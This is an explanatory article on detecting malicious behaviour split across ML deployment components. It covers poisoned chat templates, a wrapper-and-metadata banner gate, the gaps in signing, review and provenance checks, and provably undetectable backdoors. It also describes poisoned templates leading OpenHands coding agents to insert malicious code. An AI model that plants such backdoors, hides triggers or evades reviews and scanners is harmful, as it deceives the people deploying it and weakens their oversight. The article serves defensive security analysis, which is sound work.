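# Detecting malicious behaviour split across components of a machine-learning deployment pipeline

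## What a machine-learning deployment consists of and what each check verifies

A machine-learning deployment is the set of files and programs that answer a user's request. In a service built on a language model, the best-known of these is the weights file, which holds the billions of numbers that training produced. The weights do nothing without other files, which turn the user's words into input for the model, control how it generates text, edit its output and install everything on a server. A component (or artefact) is any part stored separately, such as a dataset, template, configuration file, software library or build script. The supply chain is the route that components take from their makers to the running service.

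Different people make and check different components, which gives an attacker a reason to spread harmful behaviour over several. In a split attack, the harm needs two or more components, and at least one of them looks benign when inspected alone. A conjunctive attack is a split attack in which every component looks benign alone and the harm appears only when all are present. Most routine security work consists of single-component checks, which are reviews, scans or signature checks of one component without the others. A whole-deployment check covers the exact set of components that will run together, or their joint behaviour.

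Researchers have studied the supply chain's artefacts (data, models, prompts and code) far more than the tools that train, convert, package and deploy models. These tools handle nearly every other component. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 238 papers and 31 online reports from 2018 to 2024. It counted 218 papers on artefacts, 66 on applications, 11 on the platforms that host and serve models, and 8 on the tools, with some papers counted more than once.

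### From training data to container

Suppose a company runs a help-desk assistant on an openly published language model. The model developer's staff filter and sample the training data, which is usually far more text than anyone could read. The help-desk company will probably never receive this data. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it. Training turns the data into weights. Both the developer and the company can test how the model behaves, but nobody can review weights the way a programmer reviews code, because the individual numbers have no readable meaning. The company also can't easily rely on records of training and fine-tuning, which *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes as frequently incomplete or unverifiable.

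The next step is conversion. Developers typically publish weights at full numerical precision, and someone then reduces the precision, a process called quantisation, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers do much of this work. The result is usually a GGUF file, a single binary that contains everything the model needs. In April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. The original developer does not normally vouch for these conversions, and downloaders tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

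The GGUF file also contains a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template runs on every request. It has conditions and loops, and can be hundreds of lines long. Developers assume that it only does formatting, as Fogel and colleagues observe, so they have little reason to open it. At the help-desk company, the person who chose the model has probably never seen its template.

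The wrapper is code around the model that builds its prompt or alters its output. The company's programmers write it and normally review one another's changes, although they may have started from someone else's example notebook. The wrapper takes its settings from a configuration file, which might name the model, limit the length of answers or choose a display style. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that teams often treat both kinds of file as editable interface text and don't give them the protection they give weights and binaries. A configuration change may be a one-word edit by an operations engineer who has never read the wrapper.

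Software libraries arrive through a package manager. A programmer who updates one sees the new version number but seldom the new code. Finally, a build workflow (a script that runs on an automated build service) fetches the components and assembles them into a container image, a packaged file system ready to run on a server. Platform engineers commonly scan the image for library versions with known flaws, but in many companies nobody is responsible for comparing its contents with the reviewed source. By this point at least half a dozen groups have each checked part of the deployment, but none was assigned to read the wrapper, the template and the configuration together.

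### Code review and malware scanning

Code review comes closest to testing whether a change is malicious, but it is also the hardest check to turn into evidence. The most detailed public attempt to do so is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, now at version 1.2, that grades the protection of source code and of builds on separate tracks. On the Source track, level 1 requires version control, level 2 adds a reliable history with signed records, and level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. Level 4, the highest, also requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, the official line of development.

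A level 4 record shows that two authorised people accepted a particular revision. What they understood of it stays outside the record. The rules also leave three gaps that matter for split attacks:

- The hosting system must display readable differences for plain text, but for other files this is only a recommendation. A change to a weights file can therefore reach the reviewer as little more than a new hash.
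- An approval holds for one context, such as one branch of one repository. If the wrapper and the configuration live in different repositories, each gets its own approval and no approval covers the pair.
- An organisation may give a "trusted robot" a lasting exemption from two-person review. SLSA's own example is Dependabot, a service that proposes library updates.

Malware scanners cover more files but check for a narrower range of problems. Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It gives special attention to pickle, a Python storage format that can execute code when a file is loaded. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes a public list of the code modules that each pickle file imports. Another scanner, from the security company JFrog, searches model files for embedded code, which is not always malicious, according to Hugging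 Face's *Third-party scanner* page.

A clean result means the scanner found no pattern on its list. Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with poisoned chat templates to Hugging Face, and a completed scan of one of them raised no flags. They do not blame any single scanner, because each covered the threat it was built for, and a template made of ordinary text and conditions matched none of those threats.

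### Signatures

A signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a key or identity approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The signing program computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Sigstore is a service that lets developers sign files without having to protect a key for years. In an example from Sigstore's *Threat Model*, Alice logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties her identity to a new public key, she signs the file with the matching private key, and a public log records the signature and its time. Bob, who wants to use the file, checks that the certificate names Alice, that the signature matches the file, and that she signed while the certificate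 was valid.

If all this holds, Bob knows that someone who could log in as Alice signed these bytes at that time. He does not know whether a thief had taken over her account, whether she should have signed this file, or whether the file is any good. Sigstore's guarantee excludes all three. Bob must also know beforehand, from his own policy, that Alice is the right person to sign.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing models that lists the hashes of many files and puts one signature over the list. The list can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, so a single signature can cover an exact combination of them. This comes close to a whole-deployment check, but the publisher chooses which files to list and cannot include a wrapper that the help-desk company will write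 next month. A match also shows only that the combination is the one the publisher signed, so a bad combination will pass if the publisher signed it.

IBM publishes instructions for checking its Granite models in this way, and the command includes the email address of the required signer. Without that address, a verifier would accept a valid signature from anybody. Someone also has to run the command. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* says that signing does not bring a secure supply chain any closer if no one verifies the signatures.

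### Provenance and expected sources

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source, build process and inputs used to produce a component. A signature on the finished file alone does not show where the file came from.

Many such records use the format of in-toto, an open framework for checking that authorised people carried out each step of a software project as planned. Each record, called an attestation, identifies a file by its hash and makes one type of claim about it. An example in a guest post for SLSA by in-toto's maintainers (2023) uses a chain of attestations to show that someone fetched a given version of the source, a human review passed, the tests passed, a build service produced the program, a monitor logged file access during the build, and the compiler used certain protective settings. The project's owner signs a "layout" that lists the permitted steps, who may perform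 each one, and what files may go in and out. The verifier checks the attestations against the layout.

An in-toto verifier can check much of the procedure, including whether human review took place before the build. But the claim about that review contains only the word "passed", a link and a time, so the verifier can't determine how careful the review was.

SLSA's *Build* track grades how trustworthy a build record, called provenance, is. Level 1 requires only that the record exists, and SLSA calls it trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, by isolating builds from one another and keeping the signing key away from steps controlled by the project's own scripts. Even at level 3, these protections depend on the build service itself being honest.

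A verifier checks provenance against an expected-source policy, a written rule about which repository, workflow and signer a component must come from. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification recommends checking the builder, the official source repository, the type of build and any externally supplied parameters, and rejecting parameters that the verifier does not recognise. The expected values can come from the producer or the source repository. A verifier can also accept the first version it receives and raise an alarm when a later one differs, which is convenient but offers no protection if the first version was already bad.

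This guidance has two limits that matter for split attacks. First, it assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository and has no inside access. Malicious changes that entered through the official repository therefore pass, with accurate provenance. Second, checking a component's dependencies is optional, and a component's SLSA level is independent of theirs. A wrapper can therefore have excellent provenance while loading a template that has none. Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files normally have no provenance, since they circulate without signatures or build records.

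### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the parts in a piece of software. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own guidelines to the food-safety rules that make the label believable. An AI bill of materials extends the list to datasets, models and training processes. Tan and colleagues propose binding such lists to the hashes of the files they describe. The lists would include entries for data, code, software environment and scan results, and an automatic gate would use this evidence to allow, quarantine or block each artefact. Their position paper includes an evaluation plan but no results yet. They concede that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger.

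A complete list of components would still be useful against split attacks, because nobody can examine a combination without knowing what is in it. But the list does not describe how the components interact, so it can be accurate whether or not the combination is malicious.

### Three situations that look alike

The phrase "supply-chain attack" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

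In a strict conjunction, no single component has anything wrong with it, so reviewers may read each one carefully and still miss the problem. Closer review of single files does not help much, because the malicious behaviour can be found only by examining the components together or running them together.

Harm can also be in a component that nobody reviews, as with the poisoned chat template. This is a split attack in the loose sense, because it depends on the untouched weights to carry out the template's instructions, but anyone who opened the template could find the harm there. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines, which a line-by-line comparison with the developer's original template would show. They caution that many organisations customise templates for good reasons, so the comparison would also flag many innocent changes. The remedy is to extend existing checks to the template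 file, which they have skipped.

Lastly, an attacker can put malicious code in the shipped file that is absent from the reviewed source. SLSA cites the browser extension The Great Suspender, whose publisher released software that did not come from its claimed source, and Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place users download from. The 2024 backdoor in the xz compression library partly took this form. Its payload was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the build script that activated it was only in the release archives. Provenance and expected-source policies are strongest against this kind of attack.

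An attacker can combine these, for example by putting half of a conjunction in a template that nobody reads. Distinguishing them is still useful because a defence that works well against tampering after review may do nothing against a conjunction that went through review.

### A banner in two parts

In a harmless example, the help-desk company's wrapper supports several display styles, each with its own header text. Most headers, including the default, are empty, so the wrapper on its own adds nothing. One style, labelled in the code as meant for seasonal campaigns, has a header that advertises a partner's product. A change in another repository switches the configuration file's style setting from the default to the campaign style. This is a permitted value, and an older wrapper without the styles feature would ignore it. With both changes in place, every answer opens with an advertisement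 that nobody in charge asked for.

The result of each check depends on how the two changes got in.

| Check | Both changes went through the official repositories | Someone altered both files after the official release |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Two approvals, neither for the pair | Approvals exist, but for the earlier versions |
| Malware scan | Clean | Clean |
| Signature on the weights only | Valid | Valid |
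| Signature on the whole bundle | Valid, because the official signer signed the changed files | Invalid: two hashes differ |
| Build provenance with an expected-source policy | Passes | Fails, if the build output includes both files |
| Bill of materials | Lists both files | Lists both files; shows a mismatch only if it records hashes and someone compares them |
| Reading one answer from the assembled service | Shows the banner | Shows the banner |

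The middle column is the hard case because every formal check passes and every result is correct. Only running the service exposes the banner, which is easy to spot because it appears every time. A behaviour triggered by a rare phrase would probably go undetected in a test with ordinary questions.

Arif and colleagues built a more guarded version of the same idea. Their wrapper computes one value from a marker hidden in its text and another from the whole text, and adds a banner only if both match values in the configuration metadata. They compared this with versions that kept the whole condition in one file, where someone reading the file could detect it. Signing the weights or packages but not the wrapper and metadata did not protect against the attack. They conclude that signing the full bundle blocks the attack by construction.

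That conclusion fits the situation they assume, in which an attacker modifies a published bundle and uploads it again, as in the right-hand column. It does not apply to the middle column, where the official signer has signed a bundle that contains the attack. It also depends on an expected-source policy, since the attacker could sign the altered bundle under another name.

### Who could mount such an attack

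Outsiders can most easily reach the components that a company downloads whole. The attacker whom Fogel and colleagues describe needs only the ability to publish a file that others will use. An attack split across components is harder to arrange from outside, because the victim has to adopt both parts. The gate that Arif and colleagues built also needs a secret key, which someone must supply when the service runs, for example through an environment variable. An outsider who only publishes files does not control that key.

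An insider often has access to more than one component. An engineer who can change both the wrapper and the configuration can submit the two changes weeks apart and to different reviewers. SLSA lists two-person review as a defence against insiders. It may well be a good defence against a plainly malicious change, but it offers less protection against two changes that are each reasonable on their own. SLSA does not claim to address cases where the organisation itself is malicious.

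AI coding agents, a newer possibility, can edit wrappers, configuration and build scripts in one session, as an insider could. A company might want to register an agent as a trusted robot so that its changes skip the second reviewer. SLSA restricts that status to automation whose identity and codebase no one can influence unilaterally, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that acts on whatever text enters its prompt. In 2026 Fogel and colleagues showed that a model with a poisoned chat template could make the agents in OpenHands, a software-engineering platform, insert malicious code that then passed to downstream users. Those agents were following an attacker's hidden instructions, so the experiment is not evidence about agents that decide on sabotage themselves.

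## What theory says about judging a system by its parts

A company that checks its components one at a time assumes that if every component passes a test P, the assembled system has the property S that the company cares about. P might be "a reviewer found nothing suspicious", and S might be "no answer carries an advertisement we did not approve". A conjunctive attack is a counterexample to this assumption, because every component passes P but the system lacks S.

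A stricter test would pass a component only if S holds whatever the other components are. Any system built from passing components would then satisfy S by definition, but almost no useful component would pass. A wrapper that inserts a header from a configuration file would fail because the header could be an advertisement, and a language model that follows instructions would fail too. Practical tests therefore make assumptions about the other components, usually without writing them down, and a split attack violates those assumptions.

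### Secure parts that leak when connected

Security researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s while working on military computers that handled both secret and public information. They wanted a guarantee called noninterference, which means that nothing high-clearance users do affects what low-clearance users can observe. For systems that involve chance or unpredictable timing, researchers used a related condition called deducibility security. It requires that low-clearance users cannot rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs from what they observe.

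*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes two systems, A and B, that each meet this condition. Each system exchanges any number of secret messages and, after a public "stop" signal, publicly reports whether its count of them was odd or even. A user who reads "odd" can't tell whether a secret input arrived, because the system can also send secret messages of its own at any time, and an extra one could have flipped the count.

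The two systems are then connected so that each sends its secret outputs to the other, and A also sends its stop signal to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. With no secret input from outside, the counts are equal and the reports agree. A single secret message from outside to A adds one to A's count alone, so the reports differ. A public user who reads "odd" from one system and "even" from the other therefore knows that somebody sent a secret message.

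McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which kinds of connection cause such failures. The secrecy properties he studied survive when systems run side by side, and generally survive when one system passes its output to the next. They often fail when the second system also sends output back to the first. He analysed an example by Daryl McCullough in which two connected components can each show a certain public message. When a hostile program blocks all secret traffic, both messages appear together in a quarter of runs. When it floods the system with secret traffic, they never appear together. Each component can be built to leak nothing by itself, yet the pair leaks about a sixth of a bit per signal. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback.

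Feedback is common in services built on language models, for example when an agent writes notes to a memory store and reads them back later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example, with assumed numbers, in which malicious instructions spread through two classes of agents. Within either class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak would die out, and an analyst who examined each class separately would judge both safe. But infection between the classes raises the overall growth factor to 1.092, which is enough for the early spread to sustain itself.

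Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why secrecy policies differ from ordinary requirements. An ordinary requirement, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", can be checked against a single execution. Noninterference, a secrecy policy, requires comparing executions, because one is acceptable only if another, with the secret inputs removed, is also possible and looks the same to the public. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty and define it as a set of sets of executions, whereas an ordinary property is a set of executions.

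Removing behaviours from a secure system can therefore make it insecure. For example, suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer then narrows the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy, even though the original specification permitted every remaining behaviour. Configuration files narrow software in a similar way, by fixing one of several options that the reviewed code allows.

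Designers can make security carry over from the parts to the whole system by placing a stronger requirement on each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one such requirement, restrictiveness, which a connected system meets whenever all its parts do. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects a component's future public behaviour. System B above fails this requirement because a secret message just before the stop signal changes its report.

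These theorems concern secrecy and do not apply directly to every kind of harm. An unwanted advertisement, for example, is visible in a single answer, so it violates an ordinary property. In theory, such properties are easier to establish from a system's parts, provided that each component comes with a precise statement of what it guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. Code reviews and malware scans rarely produce such a statement.

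### A payload in two random shares

Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, gives a much stronger result against inspecting parts one at a time. Let s be a malicious payload of k bits. The attacker draws a k-bit string a at random, with all 2^k possibilities equally likely, and computes b = s XOR a. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For the payload 1011 and the random string 0110, b is 1101, and XORing 0110 with 1101 recovers 1011. The attacker puts a in one component and b in another.

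The string a contains no information about s, because the attacker drew it without regard to s. Neither does b, because for any string v, b equals v exactly when a equals s XOR v, which has probability 1/2^k whatever s is. A share of a malicious payload therefore has the same distribution as a share of a harmless one. If a detector given one share raises an alarm for 30% of malicious payloads, it also raises an alarm for 30% of harmless ones, and more computing power does not help. The attacker can also split s into n shares so that any n − 1 of them together contain no information about s.

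However, the two random strings do nothing until some code in the pipeline reads both shares, recombines them and acts on the result, and that code can't itself be random noise. A reviewer who opens it can ask why a wrapper merges two unrelated pieces of data and treats the result as instructions. This is a weakness of the attack, though many legitimate programs do similar things, such as unpacking compressed files, decrypting settings, or adding the numbers in an adapter (a small file of adjustments to a model) to the original weights. The recombination step is hardest to spot in code that already has a good reason to combine files.

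The proof also compares malicious shares only with harmless shares. A practical scanner compares a component with ordinary components of the same type, and a display setting, for example, rarely contains a thousand random bytes. Random data is easy to notice because it does not compress, whereas English text typically shrinks by half or more. A scanner that looks for unexplained randomness can therefore do better than chance, at least in templates and configuration files. It would help little with a weights file, where the low-order digits of billions of numbers already look random.

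Once the service runs, the payload is in one piece, and a monitor on the assembled system may be able to observe it or its effects. Arif and colleagues' wrapper-and-metadata gate has a similar weakness, although it splits a condition across files rather than a payload, as secret sharing does.

### Payloads locked to an environment

James Riordan and Bruce Schneier proposed a related method in *Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents* (1998). A program carries an encrypted payload but not the key, which it computes from data it finds where it runs, such as a file on the machine or the contents of a web page. It also carries a one-way hash to check whether it has found the right data. An analyst who has the whole program can see that it checks for particular data, but not what that data is or what the program will do once it finds it.

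In secret-sharing terms, the environment holds the missing share. This is worse for the defender in one respect, because even a complete bill of materials would not list that share. Testing the exact production files on a different server could also miss the payload.

In another respect, the defender is better off against an environmental key than against random shares, because the key is only as hard to guess as the observation it is derived from. The proof for random shares holds even against unlimited computing power. If the key comes from one of a million plausible machine names, an analyst can normally try them all and use the stored hash to confirm the right guess. A company that is the intended target also has the right value on its own servers, so a test there, or in a faithful copy of that environment, can unlock the payload. As with secret sharing, the code that decrypts and runs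 the payload must be somewhere in the deployment, where a reviewer can find it.

### What undecidability rules out

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. Suppose such a detector D existed. Someone could write a program V that runs D on V itself, does nothing if D classifies V as a virus, and spreads if D doesn't. D is wrong either way, so no such detector can exist. The same argument applies to backdoors and any other behaviour a program can switch on or off.

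The result rules out only a detector that always gives an answer, is never wrong and works for all programs. A detector can still exist if it sometimes answers "unknown", or if it never misses a virus but raises false alarms. A list of approved hashes is an extreme example of the second kind, since it blocks every unlisted program, good or bad. Designers can also make the problem easier by restricting what a component can express. If a configuration format holds only fixed values from a short list, a checker can examine every possible file. A chat template with conditions and unrestricted loops is harder to analyse, which is an argument for simpler template languages.

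Cohen's theorem applies equally to a single program and to one split into pieces, so it does not explain why split attacks are especially hard to detect. It also has little bearing on a service that limits the length of prompts and answers, because a tester could in principle try every prompt. The practical obstacle is the number of tests, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts.

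### Counting combinations and tests

A deployment with 40 components contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each pair or group of three, the pairs would take 390 hours and the groups of three 4,940 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Updating one library would mean reviewing 39 pairs and 741 groups of three again. Companies are unlikely to review their software this way, but they could prioritise components that exchange data directly.

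Running the system takes much less work, because a single run exercises all 40 components together. If each component has one setting with two possible values, there are about a trillion complete configurations, but testers need only nine well-chosen ones to cover every combination of values for every pair of settings. Software testers call such a set a covering array. Testing with one would have exposed the campaign banner in the help-desk example, because the banner depended on only two settings.

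A behaviour with a rare trigger can take many tests to detect. Let p be the probability that one test sets it off. If the tests are independent, the probability that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this probability must be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests when p is small. If one test in a thousand sets off the behaviour, that means about 3,000 tests, and if one in a million does, about 3 million.

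An attacker can multiply the number of tests needed by splitting a trigger. Suppose a rarely used setting is active in one test in 100, and a certain phrase appears in one test in 10,000. A tester would need about 300 tests to hit the setting and about 30,000 to hit the phrase. If the harm needs both and they occur independently, the chance of triggering it in any one test is one in a million, and the tester needs 3 million tests. A tester who knew about the setting could keep it on throughout and would need only about 30,000.

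By the same formula, a tester who runs 3,000 independent tests without seeing the malicious behaviour can say with 95% confidence that p is below about one in a thousand. But p applies only to the tester's distribution of prompts and settings, and an attacker who knows that distribution can pick a trigger outside it. Matsuoka adds that an agent's trigger may depend on its tools, its memory and earlier turns of the conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify the same model inside a different agent.

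If the trigger contains a secret 64-bit value, a tester would need roughly 5.5 × 10^19 random attempts to find it, which would take about 1.8 million years at a million attempts per second.

### Backdoors that inspection of the weights cannot find

Testing then cannwork, and the remaining option is to inspect the model for the mechanism. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this also fails for some models. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

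The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two procedures. The honest procedure, Train, produces a classifier h, and the dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier h' and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the probability that D flags h' differs only negligibly from the probability that it flags h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and a difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that size.

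"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a theorem that applies to any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a mechanism that checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature, and changes the output if they do. A user who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones without the key. The theorem doesn't cover a user who opens the classifier's file, where the signature check might be visible.

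Their other main theorem also covers that user, but only for particular kinds of model. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly drawn functions of the input. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor is undetectable even to a user who has the complete classifier, the training data and those random numbers. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain high-dimensional lattice problems. A similar construction works for random networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

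Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This holds for a detector that must work against every attacker, but ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. Their theorem about fully visible models does not cover large language models. Their work does show that a backdoor in a single weights file can escape inspection without a second component.

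They also considered defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. A client could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, provided the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. The client could instead demand proof that the firm ran the right algorithm, using random numbers that the client supplied or that several parties generated jointly. That would block tampering with the random numbers. It suits a client who is only buying computing power, but is much harder to apply when the firm also chooses the training method.

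Later work has clarified which attackers have this power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule in the model, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

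Kaneko tested the argument on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When recovering the secret was equivalent to a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's result does not contradict that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers alter the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024, and that Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that some backdoors are indefensible if the attacker can choose the model's function directly. Kaneko's result also requires the defender to have a representative sample of triggered inputs. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no such sample, and Kaneko leaves open how to get one.

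Kaneko's result assumes that the defender has the weights, the system prompt and all the configuration data the model needs to run, so the defender can read any key that an attacker hides in the configuration. The result gives no guarantee for a reviewer who has only the weights. It also excludes systems that ask an outside server whether an input is a trigger. For these systems, Kaneko recommends controlling network connections, since no analysis of the model would recover a rule stored elsewhere.

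### A compiler that hides its own changes

Demanding proof of how a component was made runs into an older problem, which is that the tools that made it may be dishonest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) also cites a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, where the idea of a trap hidden in a compiler first appeared. A compiler is the program that turns readable source code into an executable file. Thompson's attack has four steps:

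1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting executable as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

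The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, and a reviewer could read every line of both without finding the password. Recompiling the compiler from its source doesn't help, because the installed executable puts the changes back each time. The installed compiler contains the harm, and an expert could in principle find it there, so the attack is not a strict conjunction. But few people read executables, and the build record would accurately state that the official compiler built the login program from its reviewed source.

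Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answers with a test that uses another compiler. In the simplest case, let A be the suspect compiler, supposedly compiled by itself from source code s, and let T be an unrelated team's compiler that can also compile s.

1. Compile s with T. Call the result B1. Its bytes will usually differ from those of A, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as s prescribes.
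2. Compile s again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, byte for byte.

If A does not contain Thompson's changes, then A and B1 are two executable versions of the same source code, s, and should do the same job. Compiling s with A produces a copy of A, and compiling it with B1 produces B2, so B2 must be identical to A. If A does contain the changes, B1 still lacks them because T compiled it from clean source. B2 then lacks them too, so it does not match A.

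The test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, since otherwise an innocent difference such as a timestamp would look like an attack. T only has to be free of changes that affect this particular source code. An attacker would find it hard to plant matching changes in two unrelated compilers. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to review the source for malicious changes.

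A company could apply the same idea to deterministic steps in a machine-learning pipeline, such as by building the program that converts weights to GGUF with two unrelated compilers and checking that both builds produce the same file. Training is harder to check because parallel hardware often adds numbers in a different order each time, so two untampered runs can end with slightly different weights. Even an exact match might not rule out a backdoor, because a verifier who repeats the training with the trainer's own random numbers will reproduce the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in those numbers.

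## Experiments with prompts, templates and configuration files

In theory, an attacker can split a payload so that neither half reveals anything about it. In three experiments from 2026, researchers built attacks from ordinary text files. All three attacks worked, and the automated checks they tried mostly failed to stop them. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to read the altered files, and in two of the experiments a single file contains the harmful step in readable form. The experiments are therefore better evidence about attacks through files that nobody reads than about split attacks that would survive a careful reading of each file.

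### A wrapper that compares itself with its metadata

The wrapper-and-metadata gate by Arif and colleagues comes closest to a conjunctive attack. The wrapper adds its banner only if two values match strings in the metadata that look like ordinary checksums. One value is a keyed hash of the hidden marker, which nobody can compute without the secret key. The other is an ordinary hash of the wrapper's own text, with comments and extra spaces removed.

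Arif and colleagues compared four versions of this setup. With a clean wrapper and clean metadata, the model's answer was unchanged. The banner appeared in the other three versions, which had a readable condition in the metadata, a plain marker in the wrapper, or the full gate. Altering one file was enough in two of these because each version follows its own rule. The metadata-only version looks only for the readable condition, and the wrapper-only version looks only for the marker. The comparison is about how easily an inspector could spot each version, and it does not test whether the full gate needs both parts.

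In tests reported in an appendix, Arif and colleagues deleted the marker, corrupted the stored keyed hash, or edited the wrapper, and the gate stayed shut each time. This is good evidence that the gate opens only when the files match. The headline gate correctness of 1.00 across all models adds little, because it only confirms that a program written to require two conditions did require them.

It is less clear that each file looks benign alone. The metadata probably does, since configuration files often contain checksums. But the wrapper contains the rest of the attack, including the branch that inserts the banner. A programmer who read it would find code that hashes its own source, uses a secret from outside the files and then changes the user's answer. The programmer might mistake this for a tamper check. TIF-BAH, the defence that Arif and colleagues propose, does compute the same hash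 of the wrapper. But a tamper check normally blocks something when the hash is wrong, while this code adds something when the hash is right. A careful reviewer would probably question that difference, but the experiment included no reviewers.

The secret key is in neither file, so the gate would stay shut at a help-desk company that only downloaded them. Arif and colleagues hosted their demonstration on Hugging Face Spaces, a service for running small web applications. They could supply the key there, and the banner appeared every time. On a company's server, the attacker would need someone who can change the settings, such as an engineer or a hosting contractor. If the key were included in public installation instructions for every user to set, an analyst could use it to open the gate in a test.

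With the key in place, the gate opens on every request, whatever the user writes. A tester would therefore see the banner in a single answer from the live service, but not on a test server without the key. This resembles the environmental keys of Riordan and Schneier, except that their payload is encrypted. The defender is in a better position here, because an analyst who has the wrapper can read what will happen if the gate opens, even without knowing whether it will.

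The gate is also fragile, because any change to the wrapper's code or wording, other than to spacing or comments, alters the hash and shuts the gate. Arif and colleagues expect such attacks to spread when developers copy and adapt example applications, but a developer who added their company's name to the wrapper's prompt text would disable the attack by accident. The design therefore suits a wrapper that victims install unchanged, such as a packaged library, better than an example notebook.

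The evaluation covered fifteen language and vision-language models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weaker evidence of generality than the number of models suggests, because the wrapper adds the banner after the model has finished writing. The choice of model mainly affects the answer's format, which in turn affects whether the banner stays visible after other software processes the answer. Arif and colleagues likewise call the gate largely model-agnostic.

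The experiment used only harmless payloads, for ethical reasons. Banners, altered disclaimers and added emphasis appeared in every trial in which the gate activated them. A payload that reordered recommendations took effect in about 17% of trials, and one that reordered cited sources in about 0.5%, mostly because the benchmark answers rarely contained a list to reorder. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about reordering, which is the most important kind of payload to detect because users would be least likely to notice it.

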